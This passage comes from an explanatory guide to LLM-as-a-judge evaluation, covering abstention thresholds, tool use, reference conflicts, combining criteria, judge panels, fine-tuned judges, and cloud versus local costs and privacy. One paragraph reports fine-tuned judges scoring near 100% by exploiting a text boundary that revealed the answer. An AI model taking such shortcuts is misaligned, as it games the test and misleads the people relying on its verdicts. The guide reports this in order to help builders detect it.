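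3. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question and adds the titles, extracts and addresses of the top results to the prompt.
4. The judge decides again. If its uncertainty is below a second threshold, the new verdict stands, and if not, the system abstains and leaves the case to a person.

The researchers set the thresholds using a sample with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then compute an upper limit on the true error rate with 95% confidence. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target, such as 20%. A pair with 20 errors in 200 accepted verdicts meets that target because its upper limit is about 14%. A pair with 2 errors in 20 has the same observed error rate, 10%, but misses the target because the smaller sample raises its limit to about 28%.

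The proof of this guarantee covers only thresholds fixed in advance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for trying many pairs.

On four sets of factual questions, with judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the method kept to the target error rate and accepted many more verdicts than a judge that relied on one mode alone. With a target error rate of 20%, the largest judge settled about 45% of TriviaQA questions without searching. That works out at 1.55 judge calls and 0.55 searches per answer, so the method uses fewer searches but more judge calls than always searching, which takes one of each. A search may also return wrong or irrelevant pages, so the calibration sample should resemble the questions the judge will face.

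### Fact-checking and running code

Searching for the whole question suits short answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) instead split long answers into separate facts, rewrote each fact to make sense alone, and checked it by web search. Their system could also run code, and a model first decided which tools, if any, suited the answers.

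Giving a simple GPT-4o judge these tools raised its accuracy from 63% to 81% on pairs of long factual answers where one answer contained planted errors. A more detailed prompt, which also had the judge write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools, and adding the tools to that judge gained only two more points. The better prompt is worth trying before a builder pays for dozens of searches per answer.

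Running code made a larger difference on hard programming problems, where accuracy rose from 38% to 72% with the detailed prompt. Part of that gain may be specific to the test, because the wrong solutions all came from GPT-4 and judges without tools preferred them to the right ones, perhaps because of their style. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4-class judges were already above 97%, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. On 116 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time.

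The judge also has to use the tool well. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter that had to be all in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. A judge without tools counted 23 Os in one letter and 20 in the other, and chose the wrong letter. A judge that wrote a short program counted 58 and 60, and found that the second letter was not all in capitals.

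Giving Qwen3 8B the same tool without further training barely changed its pairwise accuracy on a set of reasoning and coding tests (65.5% to 65.7%) and lowered its pointwise accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. After reinforcement learning with the tool, the best 8-billion-parameter versions reached 75.7% pairwise and 71.0% pointwise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, gained three to five points from the tool without this training.

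Findeis and colleagues examined 30 failures of a tool-using judge. In 9, the system had picked the wrong tool, and in 18, the judge was wrong with or without the tools. An audit of such a judge should therefore cover the tool calls as well as the verdicts.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Even a correct reference helps little if the judge ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow references by replacing true ones with false ones on four sets of factual questions. They wrote one answer to match the true reference and one to match the false one. Each judge was instructed to follow the reference it was given, and graded both answers against each reference. A random swap used another answer of the same type, such as an unrelated person's name, and a plausible swap used a believable wrong answer.

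| Judge | Fall in accuracy, random swap | Fall in accuracy, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27–49 points | 8–22 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14–60 points | 0–13 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 13–49 points | 1–19 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 2–14 points | 0–4 points |
| GPT-5 | 0–3 points | 0–1 point |

The most common error was to reject an answer that matched the false reference. When the false reference matched the judge's own answer, the drop in performance nearly disappeared. This suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on their own answers over the reference.

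Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but their results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 suggest that newer judges can largely overcome it. The problem may return if a builder switches reasoning off to get token probabilities, so the test is worth repeating in that case.

Prompting helped less. With GPT-4o on science questions under random swaps, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced the fall from 49 to 34 points. Worked examples made no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the fall to 66 points, although it helped with plausible swaps.

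The conflict may be less common in practice than these figures suggest. Judges resisted false references most on stable, well-known facts, where real references are rarely wrong, and least on facts that change quickly. When a real reference is wrong, overruling it gives the right verdict, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges do this. But then the score no longer measures agreement with the reference, and nobody learns that the reference needs correcting.

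It is safer to separate the two tasks. The grading prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has the judge extract the final answer and compare it with the reference, and forbids it to solve the problem or argue for another answer. The condensed version below adds a last line for reporting a doubtful reference:

```
Question: {question}
Correct answer: {reference}
Response: {response}

Copy the final answer from the response, or write "none".
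Does it match the correct answer? Do not solve the problem.
Grade: MATCH or NO MATCH
If the correct answer itself looks wrong, add CHECK.
This must not change the grade.
```

To check whether a judge overrules the references with its own knowledge, a team can replace the references for about 50 questions with false ones and include answers that match them. A judge that follows its instructions will pass those answers.

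### When supplied knowledge is worth its cost

The value of a reference depends mostly on how often the judge would answer such questions correctly and how many different answers would be valid. The team can measure the former by having the judge answer a sample of questions with known answers. If a is the share it gets right, the accuracy figures for GPT-4o above give a rough estimate for choosing between a right and a wrong answer:

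gain from a correct reference = a × 7 points + (1 − a) × 27 points

A judge that answers 90% of the questions correctly would gain about 9 points, and one that answers half correctly would gain about 17. The figures 7 and 27 come from one 2024 model, so a team should replace them with its own once it has graded a sample with and without references. It should also measure *a* separately for each topic, because a high average can hide a subject in which the judge knows little.

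| Valid answers | Judge usually answers correctly | Judge often answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One, or a few that a person can list | The judge's own knowledge for rough comparisons, references where a single wrong verdict is costly | A checked reference for every question |
| Many, all bound by a source | The relevant passages | The relevant passages |
| Many, with parts that a program or search can check | A tool for exact counts and calculations | Tools or search for those parts, and people for the rest |
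| Many, with no outside standard | A rubric | A rubric written by experts, and human review |

If the team only has time to write some of the references, it can have the judge answer each question several times and start with the questions where the judge's answers differ. This will miss questions that the judge gets wrong in the same way every time, so the team should also write references for a few questions chosen at random.

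## One criterion or several, and what averaging can repair

An answer can be accurate but incomplete and badly organised, so rubrics often have the judge score several criteria and combine the results. "Ensembling" can mean combining these scores, or combining results from repeated runs, several prompts or several judge models. All four methods end in an average or a vote, but they reduce different errors.

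| What varies | Errors that averaging can reduce | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A misjudgment of one criterion | A general impression that colours every criterion |
| Runs of one judge | Random variation between runs | Whatever the judge gets wrong every time |
| Prompts or strategies for one model | Errors tied to one wording or one way of checking | The model's preferences and gaps in its knowledge |
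| Judge models | One model's own preferences and blind spots | Mistakes that the models share |

Repeated runs of the same judge are the easiest way to get more scores to average. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings of each answer and found that they often differed. Averaging removes much of this noise. In Sunkavalli's essay study, repeated grading made the judges more consistent, but on three of the four sets of English essays they were still less accurate than a second trained human. Only adding other judge models can reduce the effect of one judge's bias toward a particular system, since Anand found that adding questions does not.

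### Scoring the criteria and combining them

The judge can score all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. With ten criteria, separate calls turn the 5,000 pointwise calls of the earlier example into 50,000, but the cost should grow less than tenfold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that with one call per criterion, costs rose far less than the number of requests, probably because the judge has to write a verdict on every criterion either way.

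There are four common ways to turn the criterion scores into one result:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products.
- A checklist gives the share of pass/fail requirements that the answer meets. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, scores answers this way.
- The minimum takes the lowest score, so no strength can make up for a weakness.
- Fitted weights come from human ratings. The builder finds the weights whose combined score best predicts the overall ratings that people gave. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a more elaborate version, LLM-Rubric, which fits a small network to each rater's own judgments.

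A checklist has weights too, even if nobody chose them. If three of its four items concern formatting and one concerns accuracy, formatting makes up three quarters of the score.

The rule for combining scores across criteria can change which answer wins. Suppose a judge gives answer A scores of 9 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 6 for clarity, and gives answer B scores of 6, 8 and 9 on the same criteria.

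| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.7 | 7.7 | B |
| Accuracy 60%, the others 20% each | 7.6 | 7.0 | A |
| Checklist with a pass mark of 7 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |
| Minimum | 5 | 6 | B |

If the other two criteria split the remaining weight equally, the winner changes when accuracy's weight passes 50%, so a team that can't decide whether accuracy deserves 40% or 60% doesn't yet know which answer it prefers.

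Weights matter less when the same systems do well on every criterion. *BenGER* grades legal case solutions on ten criteria worth 100 points in total. It also recomputed the ranking of 12 systems using only the seven criteria tied to the steps of legal reasoning, leaving out organisation, terminology and formal correctness, and got the same order on both sets of exam cases. However, the seven criteria carry 90 of the 100 points, so leaving out the other three could hardly have changed the ranking.

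A total score can also hide which criteria account for a difference. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examined an 18.35-point gap between model-written and student essays in Korean. Two formal criteria with near-ceiling scores accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The reliability of readers' scores was 0.82 for the total but only 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing. Conclusions about phrasing therefore require checking that criterion separately.

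### Why ten scores may be worth fewer than two

Averaging works best when errors are independent, because a score that is too high then tends to meet one that is too low. Suppose k scores each have an error with variance s², and any two errors have a correlation of c. The variance of their sum contains k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of cs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

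variance of the mean = s² × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

If each criterion's error has variance s², averaging ten criteria with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.1s² and the typical error by 68%. If each pair of errors has correlation c = 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55s² and the typical error by 26%. Adding more criteria then barely helps, because the variance can't fall below cs², which is 0.5s² here.

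The same formula gives the number of independent scores that would be equally precise:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

For ten criteria with c = 0.5, the effective number is 1.8, and even a thousand criteria could not bring it above 2.

Here c is the correlation between the judge's errors on the criteria, not between its scores. Accurate answers may also be clearer, so the two scores should then rise together even if the judge makes no errors. To estimate c, a team needs human scores for each criterion so that it can subtract them from the judge's scores and correlate the differences. The formula also leaves out constant bias, which averaging cannot remove.

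One cause of correlated errors is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the score on every criterion. Grading all the criteria in one reply can add to this effect, because the model computes each grade from text that includes the earlier grades. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between an essay's sub-scores after a statistical model accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Scoring each criterion in a separate call halved this correlation. If that reduced the error correlation c from 0.5 to 0.25, the variance of a ten-criterion mean would fall from 0.55s² to about 0.33s².

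Some halo will remain, because the same model may misread the same essay in every call. Human raters show halo too. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that LLM judges had at least as much of it as trained human raters, but a more closely matched comparison, in which both used the same rubric, found no credible excess in the judges.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call may also make less difference than expected. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three inexpensive LLM judges on 5,003 judgments of single criteria, both one at a time and with the whole rubric in view. Their main conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors were the same either way. A builder can compare the two methods on a labelled sample before paying for the extra calls.

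### One overall verdict or a list of claims

Decomposition can also mean breaking a text into claims and checking each one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether this beats a single overall verdict. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

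The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on 400 candidates from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists.

| What the judge did | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per call, ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an overall verdict using a rubric | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
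| Checked each claim in the candidate | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Checked whether the candidate covered each claim in the reference | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Did both kinds of check | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

Checking each claim in the candidate answer is a poor way to find omissions, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it worked through the reference. Checking the candidate's claims can catch misconceptions, because they contradict the reference.

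The large advantage on ASQA depends on how Zhang built the test. The complete answers were copies of the reference and the incomplete ones contained half of its answers, so listing the reference's claims nearly reproduced how the labels were made. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, checking the candidate's claims did slightly better than the overall verdict for every judge. A builder should decide whether an omission counts as a fault before choosing whether to break the reference or the candidate into claims.

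### Having experts refine the rubric

Detailed criteria help only if they are the right ones. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this at Google with patches, small code changes meant to fix a bug. Every patch had passed the test that revealed the bug, but many were still bad fixes.

The human graders also needed a shared rubric. When three engineers each wrote their own, their agreement on 52 patches was only 0.31 (Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters). Three new raters who used the same refined rubrics reached 0.66.

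To make such rubrics affordable, the researchers split the work:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric for each bug from the bug report and a known correct fix. A template asks for the cause, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes.
2. An engineer edits the draft, and a second engineer reviews the edits.
3. The judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, applies the finished rubric to every patch for that bug.

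The researchers then compared the judge's verdicts on 115 patches with the consensus of three raters. Recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepted, and precision is the share of accepted patches that were valid.

| What the judge received | Kappa | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rubric | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unedited draft | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Unedited draft written without the template | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
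| The correct fix and no rubric | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Using an unedited draft was no better than showing the judge the correct fix. The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting parts of them. They removed needless demands from 31 drafts, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and loosened 10 that accepted little besides a copy of the known fix. These edits explain most of the rise in recall. The median edit was only 14% of the draft's length.

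Part of the improvement from 0.38 to 0.57 probably comes from the design of the test. The raters could see the refined rubrics when they labelled the patches, so a judge given the same rubrics was likely to match their labels better than a judge given the drafts. Labels from engineers who had never seen the rubrics would give a fairer estimate.

How much editing a draft needs depends on the task. *Thomson* (2026) had a model extract criteria from reference answers, and people had to correct 11.95% of them. That figure is a share of individual criteria, while the 44 of 50 are whole rubrics, which need editing if even one line is bad.

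### Several strategies for one model

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, kept both the model and the criterion fixed and varied the method. Their system, SWE-Judge (also called SE-Jury), uses GPT-4o mini to grade the correctness of code, patches and code summaries with five strategies:

- grade the work directly, with or without a reference solution
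- grade it, then recheck the reasons for the grade
- decide whether it is equivalent to the reference
- write tests and predict whether the work would pass them
- list the essential properties of the reference and look for them in the work

There are six options, counting both versions of direct grading, and 57 possible teams of two or more. The system tries every team on ten human-graded examples, keeps the one whose average score correlates best with the human grades, and uses it for the rest of the dataset. The table gives the mean of three correlations with human scores (Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's).

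| Dataset | Basic prompt | All strategies averaged | Selected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa (code) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Card2Code (code) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| APR-Assess (patches) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Summary-Assess (code summaries) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Averaging all the strategies clearly improved results on two datasets but did not help on code summaries, where poor strategies seem to have cancelled out the good ones. Selecting a team of strategies helped on three of the four datasets. But ten examples are very few for choosing among 57 teams, so a team could easily win by luck. A builder who copies this method should check the winning team on examples that were not used to choose it.

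### Panels of judge models

A panel takes the average or majority verdict of several models. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) credits the idea to Verga and colleagues (2024). Their panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgments better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. Such panels are in regular use. *GIM* (2026), for example, has five mostly small models grade every response.

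Later tests are less encouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate. Each pair had also been labelled by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

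Kohli reconciles this with the earlier result by pointing out that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with a typical judge, not the best one. A panel protects a team that doesn't know which judge is best. But a labelled sample is enough to find the best one, and the other eight may then only add cost.

Changing the prompt or the voting method didn't help much. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number of votes at about 2.2, and asking for reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score by at most 0.2 points. Adding models has the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges on similar data provided only about two effective votes.

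Some of this correlation could come from the labels. If a human label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this by flipping up to 10% of their labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. Random labelling mistakes therefore explain little of the correlation, although a consistent difference between how people and models read the instructions could explain more.

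Stronger judges share more of their errors. The table shows results from Hossain and colleagues on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of its members | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

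The effective number of judges measures independence, not quality. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet they beat the more varied panel of eleven because each was right so often. On 300 harder comparisons about safety, the panel of eleven scored 71.3% and the three leading models 68.0%.

Replacing one or two judges on a panel sometimes helps. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The best replacements ranked 15th or lower individually but made different mistakes from the other judges. They made the panel's errors 25% to 56% more varied by the study's measure, though accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) goes further by selecting and weighting the judges separately for each item.

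Even a very different kind of model may make the same errors as LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts were wrong in the same way, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

Because judges share errors, even a unanimous panel can be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore looks for cases where judges without a source are likely to have missed the same false claim, and checks those against evidence. Shared errors also mean that ten verdicts on each of 100 prompts should not be counted as 1,000 separate observations. In one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, counting verdicts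 on the same prompt separately produced a "significant" difference in 28% of samples where a test with one observation per prompt found none.

Before paying for a panel, a team can label about 200 items, the number at which Kohli's estimates stabilized, and record which ones each judge gets wrong. This shows how correlated the judges' errors are and how accurate the best single judge is. The panel is worth its cost only if it is more accurate than that judge on new items.

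### When one criterion should decide

Averaging lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others, but some failures should not be offset. An answer that scores 10 on nine criteria and 0 on safety still averages 9. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, lists conditions under which a system fails regardless of its other scores. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) applies the same principle across judges, accepting a database query only if every judge approves it.

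Strict rules of this kind also reject good answers. If each of ten pass/fail criteria wrongly fails 5% of good answers, and the errors are independent, about 40% of good answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will fail at least one criterion. If the errors are correlated, fewer good answers will fail, but a unanimous jury also becomes less reliable, because judges that miss the same flaws will all approve the same bad query.

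A single criterion is also enough when only one property affects the decision, such as whether a reply reveals private data. The judge's prompt is then shorter, and the team needs only one set of human labels and doesn't have to justify any weights. If other qualities matter, the team can check for the unacceptable failure first, in a separate call, and use a weighted score only to rank the answers that pass.

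## Running the judge in the cloud or locally: cost, privacy and stability

A cloud judge runs on a provider's servers, and the builder sends it each prompt and usually pays by the token. A local judge runs on the builder's own computers, using an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. There are also several arrangements between the two.

| Arrangement | Who handles the text | What the builder pays for | Who controls the version |
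|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model through its developer's API | The developer | Tokens | The developer |
| Proprietary model through a cloud company | The cloud company, the developer or both, depending on the contract | Tokens | The developer and the cloud company |
| Open-weight model through a host's API | The host | Tokens | The host, but the builder can take the same weights elsewhere |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The builder, on the cloud company's hardware | Server hours | The builder |
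| Open-weight model on the builder's own hardware | The builder | Hardware, electricity and staff | The builder |

### How good open-weight judges are

The best proprietary judges still lead on hard tasks, but mid-sized open-weight models now come close. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of long conversations about a document. One conversation in each pair had a planted flaw, and the judge had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

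Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 Elo points. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B reached 1,695, ahead of several leading proprietary models. This gap means Gemini would be right 82% of the time on a pair that Gemma would get right half the time. GPT-5.5 came second, but it had also written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while Gemini stayed first.

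An open-weight judge does not have to be very large. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compared three candidate judges. Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 76.5% on the broader RewardBench 2. The older Qwen3-235B, which needs four servers instead of one, scored 77.5% and 76.1%. The third candidate, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored only 65.5% on RewardBench 2, so a builder cannot assume that every recent model of this size will be good enough.

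*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports similar results. On five of six preference datasets, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B were within 2.3 percentage points of the much larger Kimi K3. On the sixth, they were 6 to 10 points behind.

The ranking also depends on the task. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers judges of computer-use agents, proprietary models led and the best open-weight ones followed closely. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers translations of plain-language requirements into formal logic, an open Llama judge was closer to the human labels than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was too strict, giving its own translations 0.634 while the Llama judge gave them 0.856.

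Much smaller judges can handle narrow tasks. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on marking answers right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. The best, Phi-4, agreed with an automatic checker on 89.55% of answers while writing at most ten tokens for each. That figure somewhat overstates the judges' ability, because most of the answers were right. On GSM8K, one of the eight test sets, a judge that marked every answer right would have scored about 89%.

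Phi-4 came only ninth at scoring open-ended conversations, where its rank correlation with two large models' scores was 0.21. A reasoning version of the same model came first, at 0.57. A small judge that checks answers well may therefore grade quality poorly, so the builder has to test it on both tasks.

A cloud judge can be small too. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini to each regrade three models' answers to 615 business questions. The comparison between the three models came out much the same with each judge.

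### How far fine-tuned judges hold up

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the task, in this case correct verdicts. Al Masoud and colleagues describe fine-tuned judges as more reliable in specific domains and general models as more flexible. Experiments support the claim about reliability only when the task is close to the training data.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models to pick the right answer from a pair. Judges trained on older, weaker models' answers to mathematics problems always did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Part of that drop may be because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining on the newer answers always improved results on the same test, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which is better evidence that the judges had become outdated. Nearly all the judges also did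 worse on questions not in their training data.

A fine-tuned judge can also learn a shortcut. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges read a record of an agent's work and named the step at which it went wrong. After fine-tuning, two small Qwen models scored 99.7% to 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1. But a boundary in the text revealed the answer. When the researchers added text that continued the task past that boundary, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Before fine-tuning, the larger of the two models lost only 4.5 points when the same text was added.

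*CompassJudger-2* (2025) notes that many trained judges also work only with the specific prompts they were trained on. A builder should therefore test a fine-tuned judge on new questions, reworded prompts and answers from the newest generator, and plan to retrain it. For two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tested, training the old judge further on new answers worked about as well as retraining from scratch.

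### What the cloud charges

A cloud judge's bill follows a simple formula, which Laddha and colleagues also use:

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The table applies it to the earlier example of ten systems and 500 prompts, which takes 5,000 pointwise calls of 700 input tokens each. The table assumes ten output tokens for a bare verdict. The Claude prices are from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of 1 December 2026. The GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol prices date from 22 September, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, and the GPT-6 Astra price is from OpenAI's price table.

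| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | 5,000 bare verdicts | 5,000 verdicts with 1,000 reasoning tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.38 | $2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $7.50 | $57.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $15 | $115 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | Not possible, as it always reasons | $287.50 |

Reasoning multiplies the bill by 7.7 in this example, even though the only output the builder sees may be a single digit. Real judges vary widely in how much they write. In the test by Tang and colleagues, Opus 4.7 averaged 549 output tokens per pair and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,723, while several mid-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, a verdict with 8,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents, more than 50 times as much as one without reasoning.

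The extra tokens don't always improve accuracy. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 small judges both with a ten-token verdict and with reasoning. Eight did better on mathematics with the ten-token verdict, and eight did better on general questions with reasoning. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

Two kinds of discount suit judging well. Anthropic halves its prices for batch requests, which return results later, and OpenAI halves GPT-6 Astra's prices under a tier called Flex. Prompt caching lowers the price of text that many requests share. If 5,000 calls each include the same 2,000-token rubric, the rubric costs $20 in total at Sonnet 5.5's normal price, $1 when read from the cache, or 50 cents with the batch discount as well. The cache covers only an identical beginning, so the builder has to put the rubric at the start of the prompt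 and the candidate after it. The standard cache lasts five minutes after each write.

Long source documents can raise the price. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

### When a local judge breaks even

The cost of a local verdict depends on how busy the server is:

cost per verdict = hourly cost of the server / verdicts per hour

Suppose a rented server costs $4 an hour and can produce ten bare verdicts a second. A builder should replace these assumed figures with a current price quote and the results of a speed test on real prompts. At full load, the server produces 36,000 verdicts an hour at $0.11 per thousand. Left on all day, it costs $96 regardless of how many verdicts it produces. The last column shows how many verdicts a day would bring the cloud bill to the same amount.

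| Cloud judge | Cost per 1,000 bare verdicts | Break-even volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.075 | 1,280,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5, batch price | $0.75 | 128,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $1.50 | 64,000 |
| Opus 5.5 | $3.00 | 32,000 |

The server can produce at most 864,000 verdicts a day, so on these assumptions it never becomes cheaper than Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. It breaks even with Sonnet 5.5 at about 7% of that capacity. The right comparison is with the cheapest cloud judge that agrees well enough with human labels, which may not be the one the team uses now.

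A team with occasional work can also rent the server only when needed. The 5,000 verdicts in the example would take a little over eight minutes and cost 56 cents, not counting the time to load the model. Staff time matters more at this scale, since the $500 spent on an engineer's time could instead buy about 333,000 bare verdicts from Sonnet 5.5.

Using an open-weight model through a host's API avoids paying for an idle server and most of the set-up work. Tang and colleagues paid $0.0023 per pair for Gemma 4 31B this way, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

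Any break-even figure soon goes out of date. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. GPT-6 Luna arrived less than two months later at half the input price. Together, the two changes made a bare verdict about ten times cheaper, which raised the break-even volume for a local server about tenfold.

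### What leaves the organisation

A judge's prompt often contains more sensitive text than the product the judge evaluates. Besides the user's question and the candidate answer, it may include a reference answer, the source documents and graded examples from other users. The rubric may reveal how a company screens applicants or detects fraud, and the verdicts show where the company's product fails.

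Before sending real data, the team should check that the contract for its exact product and account states how long the provider keeps prompts and outputs, whether the provider may train on them, when its staff may read them, and which other companies handle them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a written contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf.

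Since 29 May 2026, OpenAI has kept prompt caches for 24 hours by default for customers without "zero data retention", an arrangement that limits what the company stores. Before then, it kept them only in memory by default. OpenAI also runs automatic checks for misaligned behaviour on some agent work with GPT-6 Astra. These checks can stop a conversation for review, which could affect a judge that uses tools.

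Both companies let customers choose where processing takes place, usually for about 10% more. Anthropic's surcharge is for US-only processing. Choosing a region doesn't determine how long the provider keeps the text or who can read it.

In a private cloud contract, the names of the model and the cloud company are not enough to identify who operates the service. For example, a team can buy Claude through Google Cloud in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google, with separate price lists.

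### Removing sensitive details first

A team can also keep the strong cloud judge and remove sensitive details before the text leaves:

1. A local program finds names, addresses, account numbers and similar details.
2. It replaces each one with a label, using the same label for the same person throughout the prompt.
3. The cloud judge evaluates the version with labels.
4. The table that links labels to real details stays on the local machine.

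The program will miss some details, and the remaining text may still identify someone, as in "PERSON_1, the only heart surgeon in the village". EU law still treats the text as personal data if someone can link a label to a person.

Redaction can also remove information the judge needs. If it replaces every date with a label, the judge can't check whether a summary puts the events in the right order. The team can measure this effect by running the cloud judge on invented records with and without redaction and counting how many verdicts change.

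### What local running does not solve

Running the judge locally keeps the text away from the model's developer, but prompts may remain in server logs, error reports and backups, where staff who couldn't open the original records can read them. If the judge can search the web, its queries still go to an outside company. On a rented server, the cloud company controls the physical machine.

The judge's logs hold a second copy of any sensitive data in the prompts, so the team needs access rules and deletion dates for them. These can conflict with reproducibility, because repeating an evaluation requires the full prompts. One compromise is to keep full logs only for a fixed test set without personal data, and to store only the verdict, settings and an identifier for everything else.

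### Why the same prompt can get different verdicts

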